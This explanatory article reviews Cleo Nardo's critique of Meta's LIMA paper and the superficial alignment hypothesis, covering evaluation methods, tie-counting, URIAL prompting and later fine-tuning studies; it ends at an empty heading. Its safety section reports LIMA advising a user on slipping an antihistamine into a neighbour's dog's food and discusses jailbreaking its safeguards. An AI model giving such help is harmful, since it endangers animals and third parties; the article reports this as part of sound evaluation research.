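# Cleo Nardo's "Less is less for alignment" and the superficial alignment hypothesis

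## What LIMA did and why its authors call alignment superficial

"MetaAI: less is less for alignment" is a 2023 post by Cleo Nardo on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. It responds to "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", a paper from Meta AI by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They took a language model that had only learned to predict text and trained it further on 1,000 example prompts and responses. People often liked the resulting chatbot's answers as much as those of the leading commercial systems. The researchers concluded that the training that turns a language model into an assistant mostly teaches it a style, and they named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. Nardo argues that the experiment does not support the hypothesis, and that the hypothesis is probably false.

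### From text predictor to assistant

The first and largest stage in making a chatbot is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but it makes a poor assistant, because in ordinary text a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models typically fail by repeating the question, inventing further ones, or adding background without answering.

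Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Its simplest form is fine-tuning, in which developers give the model prompts paired with good responses and train it to reproduce the responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds further steps. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model, had people rank its outputs, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

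Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of using an AI to do much of the judging that humans would otherwise do. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training a harmless assistant from a short list of written principles, with no human labels for harmful outputs. In Fortune's (2026) summary, the model critiques and revises its own responses using those principles. Anthropic has changed the method considerably since 2023, and its Claude models now also write training data and rank possible responses using the principles.

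In the LIMA paper, "alignment" covers all of this post-training, and the goal is a model that answers as a helpful assistant would. Ouyang and colleagues use the word similarly, for a model that follows its users' intent and does not produce untruthful, toxic or useless text. Neither usage concerns catastrophic risk. On LessWrong, by contrast, "alignment" usually means ensuring that very capable AI systems do not work against human interests. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) write "adapted" where others write "aligned", to avoid confusion with the AI safety literature.

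### The hypothesis and its corollary

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that what a model knows and can do is "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment then shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to pick, meaning which of the many styles of text it has seen suits a conversation with a user. Pretraining text contains forum quarrels, encyclopedia entries, sales copy and patient explanations, and a base model can imitate any of them. On this view, post-training teaches the model to stick to patient explanations, which it could already write.

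From this Zhou and colleagues draw a corollary: if alignment is largely about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a base model. Their experiment tests this corollary, so it bears on the hypothesis only indirectly. A thousand examples might be enough to teach a model a modest new skill, so success with a small set would not prove that the model already had the skill. A style could also take a great many examples to learn, in which case the experiment could fail even if the hypothesis were true.

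### One thousand examples

The starting point was LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. Of the 1,000 training examples, 750 came from online communities:

- 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, half of them on science and technology
- 200 from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles
- 150 from a Reddit forum where users write stories to a given premise

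The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, editing some of them slightly. The whole set has roughly 750,000 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues took the highest-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. They then dropped answers that were too short, too long, in the first person or dependent on other answers. They wrote their own examples in one tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. As a result, the responses read as if a single helpful assistant had written them, though the prompts varied widely. Thirteen prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the responses to these were full or partial refusals.

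The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning or human preference data, and ran it for 15 passes over the examples. They then picked a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its answers to 50 prompts they had set aside. They had to choose by hand because the standard measure of how well a model predicts unseen text got worse as the answers got better.

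For the main test they used 300 new prompts, 230 by a second group of the paper's authors and 70 from Reddit. (They concede in a footnote that the two groups had been in significant contact, so the training and test prompts share some assumptions.) Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside a rival's and chose the better one, or neither. There were five rivals:

- Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA base model after fine-tuning on 52,000 examples
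- DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF
- Bard, Google's chatbot
- Claude, from Anthropic, trained with Constitutional AI
- GPT-4, from OpenAI, then widely considered the best model available

People judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than Alpaca. This is arguably the most telling of the five comparisons because both models started from the same base model and Alpaca was trained on 52 times as many examples. The other four rivals were built on different base models, so a win or loss against them could come from either stage of training.

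The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses on their own merits. They rated 50% excellent and found that 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, the results were only slightly worse, with 45% excellent and 20% failing.

### Why more data seemed to add little

To find out why the small set worked, Zhou and colleagues varied one property of the training data at a time, using a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's responses from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by 0.5 points over an unfiltered sample of the same size. Training on Stack Exchange, which has a wide range of questions, gave better results than training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to". Using up to 16 times as much data did not noticeably change the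 grade.

This is decent evidence about style but weaker evidence about anything else. Under the grading instructions, only responses that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists can get the top mark, so the grade partly measures format. If the extra data had made the model better at algebra, for example, the improvement might well not have shown up in a general helpfulness score.

The dialogue test bears more directly on the hypothesis. Each of the 1,000 training examples contains only one exchange, yet LIMA could refer back to earlier turns in a longer conversation, though in six of ten test conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, ten of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns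 to 1 in 46. Similarly, after they added six examples with formatting constraints, the model could write a marketing plan with the sections a user had specified, although no example was a marketing plan.

Zhou and colleagues infer that the model had already learned to converse in pretraining and that the 30 dialogues merely brought the ability out. That seems the natural reading, since 30 dialogues are very few for learning conversation from scratch. But the test covers ten conversations that the researchers labelled themselves, and keeping up a dialogue is largely a matter of format, so the jump is less surprising than a similar one in mathematics would have been.

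They concede that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up. They add that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response.

### Comparing models token by token

LIMA's evidence is indirect because it shows how good the final answers are but not what fine-tuning changed. Lin and colleagues examined that change directly, and their paper is probably the best support for the hypothesis since LIMA.

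They first had an aligned model (one that has been through post-training) answer a question, always choosing its most probable next token. Then, for each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and ranked all possible next tokens by the base model's probabilities. The "base rank", η, is the rank of the token the aligned model chose. A position is unshifted if η = 1, marginal if η is 2 or 3, and shifted if η is greater than 3.

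With Llama-2-7B as the base model and its official chat version as the aligned one, 77.7% of positions across 1,000 questions were unshifted, or 92.2% including the marginal ones. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, and overall only 5–8% of positions shifted. The tokens at those positions mostly affected the answer's style ("Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember") or expressed caution ("cannot", "sorry"). Factual content was mainly at unshifted positions. In an answer about a Chihuahua, for example, the base model would have picked the breed's name, weight and length by itself. The two models also differed less as an answer went on.

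A weakness of the method is that it gives the base model the opening of the answer. Given "Thank you for asking! The", the model continues fluently to the right answer. It therefore had the knowledge, but it would seldom have written that opening on its own. Counting positions also gives every token the same weight, even though a single "cannot" near the beginning can turn a compliant answer into a refusal.

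Later work on reinforcement learning shows that a low count of changed tokens does not imply a small change in ability. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team studied models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. On competition mathematics, the trained model's predictions barely differed from the base model's at more than 83% of token positions under one training method, and more than 98% under another. Yet when the team swapped a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's output as it wrote, the accuracy gains returned. A similarly small number of swaps in the other direction erased them. The study also gives the hypothesis some support, since training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model.

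Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied a version of the token comparison to a model that reasons at length before answering. The share of positions where it differed from ordinary models fell to about 20% during a response, then rose back to around 30% and stayed there. They conclude from this that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. The reasoning model had 32 billion parameters and the ordinary models had far fewer, so size may explain some of the difference, although a small reasoning model from the same family matched the large one throughout. Most of the differing tokens were again stylistic on the surface, such as "wait" and "perhaps".

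### URIAL: a prompt in place of training

If post-training changes so little, a good prompt might do the same job. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt placed before every question to a base model. It contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three sample questions with answers. Two of the answers open with a greeting and set out numbered points, and the third is a polite refusal to help torture a friend who stole some money. The base model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters.

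Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 prompts they had assembled, with OpenAI models scoring the answers from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with a plain prompt and 4.33 with URIAL. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their official tuned versions did. However, Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, which they think may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

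In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, a standard benchmark that scores answers to a question and a follow-up out of 10. The tuned models scored higher than the base models using URIAL, and the gap was very wide for some of the most capable base models.

| Base model | Lin and colleagues, out of 5: URIAL / tuned | Zhao and colleagues, out of 10: URIAL / tuned |
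|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 / 4.47 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 4.63 / 4.44 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 / 4.67 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | not tested | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 6.50 / 8.99 |

Much of the shortfall comes from follow-up questions, where GPT-4's base model with URIAL scored 5.04 against 9.03 for the tuned GPT-4. URIAL's samples contain no follow-ups, and extending them to two exchanges helped, much as the 30 dialogues had helped LIMA. Adding samples stopped helping after 10 to 30, whereas fine-tuning on the same kind of data kept improving one of the two models tested up to 4,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success comes from the settings for choosing tokens. With those settings and no samples, one Mistral base model scored 6.61, against 7.00 with URIAL. This small difference makes URIAL less impressive,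 but it fits the idea that base models can already follow instructions.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, found that URIAL did better than a plain prompt but worse overall than tuning, with a wider gap in Spanish and French than in English. The gap also varied by model. In English, URIAL scored 4.27 out of 5 with EuroLLM 9B, against 4.29 for the tuned version, but only 3.85 with Llama 3.1 8B, against 4.62. The Llama models had been trained on preference data and the EuroLLM models had not, which Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest is a likely reason for the difference.

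## Nardo's objections to how LIMA was tested

Nardo wanted the superficial alignment hypothesis to be true. In *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* (2023), Nardo explains that it would suggest an easy way to build a safe and competent oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Developers could pretrain a model on the whole internet and then fine-tune it on a curated set of safe, competent responses. Fine-tuning on curated alignment research might likewise produce an AI alignment researcher. The hypothesis would also have supported "Simulators", a series of posts by the pseudonymous writer Janus, whose intuitions Nardo shares. Janus describes a base model as a simulator that can imitate the many kinds of writer in its training text.

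Nardo was therefore "pretty excited" to read the paper, which came out in May 2023, but then called it "straightforwardly misleading". Nardo mainly disputes the claim by Zhou and colleagues that LIMA's ability "to compete with the state of the art" after so little fine-tuning strongly supports the hypothesis. Six of Nardo's seven numbered remarks concern the experiment. The seventh is an independent, theoretical argument that a few examples cannot make a model safe.

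### Preference as a measure of quality

LIMA's main result comes from asking people which of two responses they preferred. Nardo considers this a bad proxy for what users care about, such as whether a chatbot can pass a law or medical exam, write Python code that meets a specification, or do worthwhile alignment research. A crowd worker who compares two confident answers to a legal question may well not know which is correct. In a separate forum comment, Nardo made the point more mildly, doubting "how well this metric tracks what people care about".

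LIMA's lead author, Chunting Zhou, partly agrees. In a talk posted in July 2023, Zhou said that evaluation is hard, and that judging the truthfulness of answers to specialist questions is especially hard without expert annotators.

Nardo also asks whether the researchers ran "zero tests other than human evaluation". This is too strong, because besides having ChatGPT grade the smaller models, they repeated the whole comparison with GPT-4 as the judge.

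GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order as the human judges did, but further apart. When GPT-4 judged instead of people, LIMA's combined share of wins and ties fell from 43% to 34% against GPT-4 itself, and from 46% to 37% against Claude. It rose from 65% to 77% against DaVinci003 and from 74% to 83% against Alpaca. GPT-4 may favour its own writing, but that would not explain why it also rated LIMA lower against Claude than people did.

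Still, all these tests depend on a person's or a model's overall impression of a response. The researchers never scored LIMA on questions with known answers, which is essentially Nardo's complaint.

One commenter called the critique "a bit overstated" and guessed that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks. Models may have seen the test questions during training, and crowdsourced benchmarks can contain wrong or useless items. Some benchmark designers also select questions because models get them wrong, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

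These are real problems, though LIMA's human judgments were fairly consistent. LIMA gave a pair of annotators one point when they agreed and half a point when only one of them called a tie, and pairs of crowd workers scored 82%. But people can agree with each other and still all be impressed by the same wrong answer. Preference tests and benchmarks tend to fail in different ways, so the case for running both seems strong.

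### Counting ties as successes

The LIMA paper's best-known figure is that LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Nardo objects that this figure combines wins with ties. LIMA won only 18% of the comparisons and tied in 25%. Counted the same way, GPT-4's responses were equivalent or preferred in 82% of cases. The word "equivalent" also overstates the similarity, because annotators chose that option when they thought neither response was significantly better.

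The generous framing carried over into press coverage. The Decoder ran the headline *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level*, even though LIMA lost to GPT-4 about three times as often as it won.

To remove the ties, Nardo estimates what would have happened if the annotators had been forced to choose. Let X be the strength of an annotator's preference for GPT-4's response over LIMA's, so that X is negative when LIMA's is better. Nardo assumes that X follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that annotators call a tie whenever X lies between −ε and ε. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the published figures give two equations:

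- LIMA wins: Φ((−ε − μ)/σ) = 0.18
- LIMA wins or ties: Φ((ε − μ)/σ) = 0.18 + 0.25 = 0.43

The corresponding z-scores are −0.915 and −0.176. Averaging them cancels ε and leaves −μ/σ = −0.546. An annotator who had to choose would pick LIMA whenever X is below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−0.546), or about 29%.

Two simpler ways to handle ties are to give each side half of them or to drop them and count only the decided cases. The table compares these methods, with all figures in per cent.

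| Rival | LIMA's wins / ties / losses | Wins plus ties | Nardo's estimate | Ties split evenly | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 74 | 64 | 63.5 | 67 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 65 | 54 | 54.5 | 56 |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 58 | 45 | 45.5 | 44 |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 46 | 34 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 43 | 29 | 30.5 | 24 |

Nardo assumes a normal distribution, but splitting the ties evenly gives almost the same numbers. Dropping the ties makes LIMA look worse in the comparisons it usually loses, because that assumes the close cases would have split in the same proportion as the clear ones.

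Bard is the only rival for which the method changes the apparent winner. The abstract's 58% suggests that LIMA was ahead, while every other method puts it behind. But with 300 prompts and one judgment on each, sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so the results against Bard and DaVinci003 are both close to a draw.

So Nardo is right that the abstract makes LIMA's results look better than they are, but it is less clear that those results count against the hypothesis. If abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, a model with better pretraining should usually win, and GPT-4 probably had a much stronger base model. LIMA could therefore lose to GPT-4 even if the hypothesis were true. A commenter made a related argument in LIMA's defence, that GPT-4 was the best model available and so a much harder standard than a model trained with the same computing power.

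The result against Claude is somewhat worse for LIMA. Zhou and colleagues say Claude has 52 billion parameters, fewer than LIMA's 65 billion, yet people preferred Claude's responses more than twice as often as LIMA's. That might reflect Anthropic's more elaborate post-training, but it might equally reflect better pretraining data.

LIMA beat Alpaca, the one rival with the same base model, under every evaluation method. But Alpaca's training examples came from an automatic process that favoured quantity over quality, so LIMA's win shows that a small, carefully made training set can beat a large one made carelessly. Testing whether heavier post-training adds anything would have required a version of LLaMA 65B trained with RLHF, which the researchers did not build. In her talk, Zhou listed comparing fine-tuning with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, among the questions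 still to investigate.

### What RLHF is for

Nardo's third remark is that LIMA's test does not measure what RLHF was meant to achieve. According to Nardo, developers designed RLHF to make a model less likely to produce illegal, harmful, abusive, false or deceptive text, not specifically to win preference tests. Nardo imagines a chatbot that gives slightly better responses than its rival but abuses the user 10% of the time. If it loses every comparison in which it is abusive and wins 60% of the rest, its win rate is 0.9 × 60%, or 54%. It therefore beats its rival in the test, although anybody would rather deploy the rival.

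This is doubtful as history. RLHF learns from human preferences, and Ouyang and colleagues judged their own model partly by a preference test. They wanted the model to be safe, but they also wanted it to please users. Zhou and colleagues describe the purpose of post-training as fitting models to "end tasks and user preferences". On that description, a preference test is a fair way to compare LIMA with DaVinci003.

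This objection doesn't affect the example of the abusive chatbot, which depends only on how averages work. An average over 300 prompts is a poor measure of rare but serious failures, and only 30 of LIMA's test prompts were sensitive. Zhou and colleagues also drew just one response per prompt from each model. A chatbot that answers well nine times out of ten and terribly the tenth would usually look fine in such a test. LIMA's consistency was worth measuring, given what the researchers concede about unlucky samples.

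### The safety test

Zhou and colleagues did test safety separately, using the 30 sensitive prompts. LIMA, which had 13 such prompts in its training set, responded safely to 24 (80%), including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

LIMA refused some requests, such as one for a celebrity's address, but did worse when the malice was implicit. One user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural". LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

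Nardo objects that the researchers chose most of the test prompts themselves. Nardo cites Schneier's law, named after the security expert Bruce Schneier, which holds that anyone can create a code they can't break themselves. In Nardo's view, the test shows only that the researchers were not clever enough to jailbreak their own model by finding prompts that get around its safeguards.

This objection does not quite fit what happened. LIMA gave unsafe responses to one in five sensitive prompts and to four of the ten malicious ones, and the dog example involved no special trickery. Schneier's law is a warning against trusting a good result from a friendly tester, and this result was not especially good. The law does suggest that a determined attacker would have succeeded more often, so the 80% safe-response rate is better treated as a rough ceiling on LIMA's safety than as an estimate of it.

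The sample is also tiny. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 63% to 90% for all the sensitive prompts. For the malicious ones it runs from about 31% to 83%, so the model could usually comply or usually refuse. These intervals account only for chance, not for any bias in how the researchers wrote the prompts.

Nardo's better complaint is that the paper gives no safety figures for the other models. Without them, readers cannot tell whether LIMA's 80% was normal for a chatbot in April 2023 or unusually poor. One commenter thought the researchers had run the same prompts on every model, but Nardo replied that they had tested only LIMA on the 30 safety prompts.

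Both were partly right. The 30 prompts belonged to the main test set of 300, and the researchers had collected every rival model's responses to all 300, but they reported safety results only for LIMA. They could therefore have made the comparison Nardo wanted just by reading and labeling 150 existing responses. Nardo guessed that testing the other models might take two to five hours and would have turned the prompts into a small benchmark.

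### Missing benchmarks and too few measurements

For Nardo, benchmarks are the way out of the problem that Schneier's law describes. A developer who fails to jailbreak a chatbot cannot tell whether the chatbot is secure or the developer is bad at jailbreaking. A standard test that others wrote, and on which other models have scores, helps to settle the matter. Nardo names four that Zhou and colleagues might have used:

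- MMLU, which tests general knowledge
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods
- HellaSwag, which tests commonsense inference
- MACHIAVELLI, which tests for unethical behaviour

Nardo thought it very unusual for a paper of this kind to use no benchmarks, and checked every reference in the bibliography to be sure. Zhou and colleagues still published the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference.

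A commenter replied that there were no good benchmarks for alignment and that Nardo's four benchmarks were not very relevant. The commenter said that MMLU and HellaSwag measure capability, which alignment training was very unlikely to improve, and that TruthfulQA came closest but covered only one difficulty and not jailbreaks. The commenter also thought MACHIAVELLI was much too narrow to test how unethical a model is in general. Dan H, one of its creators, answered that it was meant to be that broad and included measures of deception, power-seeking and killing. The commenter apologised but still doubted that it was a good test. MACHIAVELLI would also be difficult to use with LIMA, because it requires a model to pick an action in a scenario, whereas LIMA is meant to answer queries.

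Nardo conceded that MMLU and HellaSwag are not alignment benchmarks and said they were only examples of using the standard test for a given property. To measure toxicity, for instance, LIMA's researchers could have used existing standard tests. To measure alignment itself, Nardo recommended a set of evaluations from Anthropic, but thought competitors such as Meta were unlikely to adopt it.

Nardo may have conceded too much here. The superficial alignment hypothesis is largely a claim about capabilities, so capability tests are relevant to it even if they aren't evidence about safety. It predicts that a model will score about the same on a test like MMLU before and after post-training, if the base model's prompt makes the format clear. The commenter's remark that alignment training did not improve capabilities in existing models is close to what Zhou and colleagues believe. If it is true,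 benchmark results would probably have helped their case.

In the sixth remark, Nardo generalises the complaint, drawing on John Wentworth's post "You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring". Wentworth advises researchers to assume that an experiment will fail to measure what they intend, and so to measure many other things as well. Nardo estimates that LIMA's published results contained about 10 to 50 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Nardo gives no derivation, but the figure seems about right for the human preference test. Its five comparisons give ten independent percentages. If each percentage is accurate to within five points, it distinguishes roughly ten possibilities, which is a little over three bits, for a total of about 33 bits.

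Wentworth's warning applies well to LIMA. People may prefer a response because it is correct, or because it is long, orderly and polite. If fine-tuning mostly teaches style, as Zhou and colleagues believe, a test that rewards style will make a fine-tuned model look good whether or not its answers are right. However, Nardo's post does not discuss the paper's experiments with 30 added dialogues and six examples with formatting constraints, which are arguably better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison with GPT-4.

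In the comments, Nardo went further and argued that the results are evidence against the corollary, because researchers choose what to publish and the paper would presumably have included benchmark scores if LIMA had done well. Zhou's talk lends this some support. She said LIMA was still weak at coding and mathematics because the base model had not seen enough of either in pretraining and the 1,000 examples included few good ones on these subjects.

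A poor mathematics score would fit the hypothesis if the base model was the main cause. The missing benchmarks are therefore a good reason to doubt that LIMA rivalled the leading chatbots, but only a weak reason to think the hypothesis false. A better test would run the same benchmarks on the same base model before fine-tuning, after a little fine-tuning and after a lot, as later studies have done.

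## Whether a few examples bring out what a model can do

Later studies ran the kind of test Nardo had asked for, scoring fine-tuned models on benchmarks as well as on how much people or GPT-4 liked their answers. The results support Nardo's distrust of preference tests, but also much of what Zhou and colleagues believed about pretraining.

### When raters and benchmarks disagree

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which came out the same month as LIMA, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. They used tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers, mostly shared online by users. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the resulting outputs equal to or better than ChatGPT's (LIMA's figure also counted ties). Yet on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the imitation models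 scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower. Adding more conversations did not help.

Gudibande and colleagues attributed the mismatch to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also gave a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second attempt. One imitation answer about reinforcement learning algorithms sounded confident and was laid out like ChatGPT's, but it was completely wrong. Nardo suspected that LIMA's raters missed errors like this.

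The flat benchmark scores support LIMA on a different point, which is where a model's capabilities come from. Fine-tuning on general conversation added little or nothing to what the models could do, while a larger base model scored clearly better. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly trains the model to use knowledge it already has.

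Narrower training data did raise scores, however. Fine-tuning on 6,000 trivia questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27 on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall on which ChatGPT scored 31. Fine-tuning the same model on general conversation had lowered its score to 15. The trivia may have taught the model some facts, but the test accepts only exact answers, so part of the gain may come from learning to reply in a few words.

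Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, fine-tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's 1,000 training examples. They compared these with versions trained on 56,200 to 59,300 instructions, which included many tasks of the kind found in benchmarks. Across 34 benchmarks, the LIMA-tuned models beat the base models but did worse than the versions trained on more data. However, GPT-4 rated the LIMA-tuned 30B model's answers above those of the 30B version trained on more data 60.7% of the time.

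To test whether 1,000 examples were too few, Jha and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from the set of 56,200 and trained the 30B model on those alone. It matched the benchmark scores of the model trained on all 56,200, though the 7B model needed 5,000 examples to do the same. So LIMA's examples fell short because of their content, not their number. A model trained on LIMA's 1,000 and the random 1,000 together came close to the full set's benchmark scores, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the model trained on LIMA's examples alone in 46.7% of cases, which is nearly even.

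That is good evidence for the corollary, and in one respect better than LIMA's own, since nobody had to pick the 1,000 benchmark-style examples with care. But most of these benchmarks require only a short or multiple-choice answer, so there may not be much to learn beyond the format. Tasks that require several steps are a harder test of the corollary.

### More examples, fewer reasoning errors

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tried two such tasks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems. SubQA consists of questions that take two steps to answer, such as which government post was held by the actress who played a certain character. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of each task. They measured accuracy and had GPT-4o choose between the answers, using the judging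 prompt from the LIMA paper. All figures are in per cent.

| Task | Accuracy: LIMA-tuned / task-tuned | Judge preferred: LIMA-tuned / task-tuned / neither |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7 / 46.5 | 84.4 / 0.24 / 14.2 |
| SubQA | 21 / 36 | 20 / 57 / 23 |

On mathematics, the judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly preferred the model that got about one problem in seven right to the maths-tuned model, which got nearly half right. The maths-tuned model had learned to write terse chains of sub-questions and answers, and GPT-4o apparently preferred the chattier style. On SubQA, the judge did favour the more accurate model. LIMA's headline result consists of preference figures, which can't show on their own whether the judge favoured the more accurate model.

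Because every model here had 1,000 examples, the comparison shows only that the content of the examples matters. To study their number, Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on progressively larger sets and found that accuracy follows a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and a larger b means that each extra example adds less. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, the fitted curve is P = 19.47 × D^(1/7.66). It gives about 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, the whole training set. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. In coding, where b is 23.43 for the same model, a tenfold increase multiplies accuracy by only 1.10. The mathematics curve must flatten eventually, since it would otherwise pass 100% at roughly 280,000 examples.

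This curve gives both sides some support. Accuracy is still rising at 1,000 examples, so a small set is not enough if "enough" means that more data would no longer help. But the first 100 examples already give more than half the accuracy that 7,500 give.

To see what the extra examples improve, Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error, for the base model and versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

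This is probably the most direct evidence against the idea that post-training teaches only style, but it does not quite show that fine-tuning created a new ability. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have improved their reasoning or just learned to apply it effectively. A model that could already reason, but unreliably, would also make fewer mistakes with practice.

In their last experiment, on knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the cutoff of Llama-3-8B's pretraining data and wrote two-step questions about them. Fine-tuning the base model on the events raised its accuracy from 12% to 37%. A version that had first practised two-step reasoning on older material went from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can evidently add facts, and earlier post-training helps a model use them. Zhou and colleagues had said only that models learn "almost entirely" in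 pretraining, so learning about 100 events hardly refutes them. But Raghavendra and colleagues have good reason to call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

### Drawing out abilities or creating them

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, accepts much of LIMA's account but rejects the word "superficial". In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviours already in the base model. Lambert compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains a lot of speed by adjusting everything else. Lambert's team raised a small model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 by changing the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

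Lambert calls gains of that size "far from 'superficial'" and says that a few thousand examples that improve chat do not always improve harder skills. Lambert (2026) repeats both the theory and the criticism in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", because post-training can be superficial in the sense of adding little knowledge and still make an enormous difference to how well a model performs. Lambert also admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that it appeared in pretraining.

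The closest successor to LIMA in reasoning is *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers chose 817 hard mathematics problems with detailed solutions from a pool of tens of millions of problems. Training on these raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. An older Qwen model of the same size reached only 10.0% with the same examples, which Ye and colleagues attributed to weaker pretraining. However, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so the 817 examples added to a much larger effort. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also often seems to bring out existing abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem,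 but the base models did better when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, raised the base model Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78% on a mathematics benchmark just by starting its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

Some evidence points the other way. Wang and colleagues found no such opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and Olmo's developers had already put worked reasoning, most of it beginning with "Okay", into the later part of its pretraining. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve, and they limit their conclusion to current reinforcement learning methods. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a base model given 64 attempts at each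 problem could solve all 29 that training had apparently taught it. It also reports that much longer training brought modest real gains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by combining steps the model can already do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still called the question debated. Drawing out existing abilities seems to explain most of the gain from short training runs on small open models, but extending that conclusion to the leading laboratories' much larger runs would be risky.

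### Measuring how much has to be added

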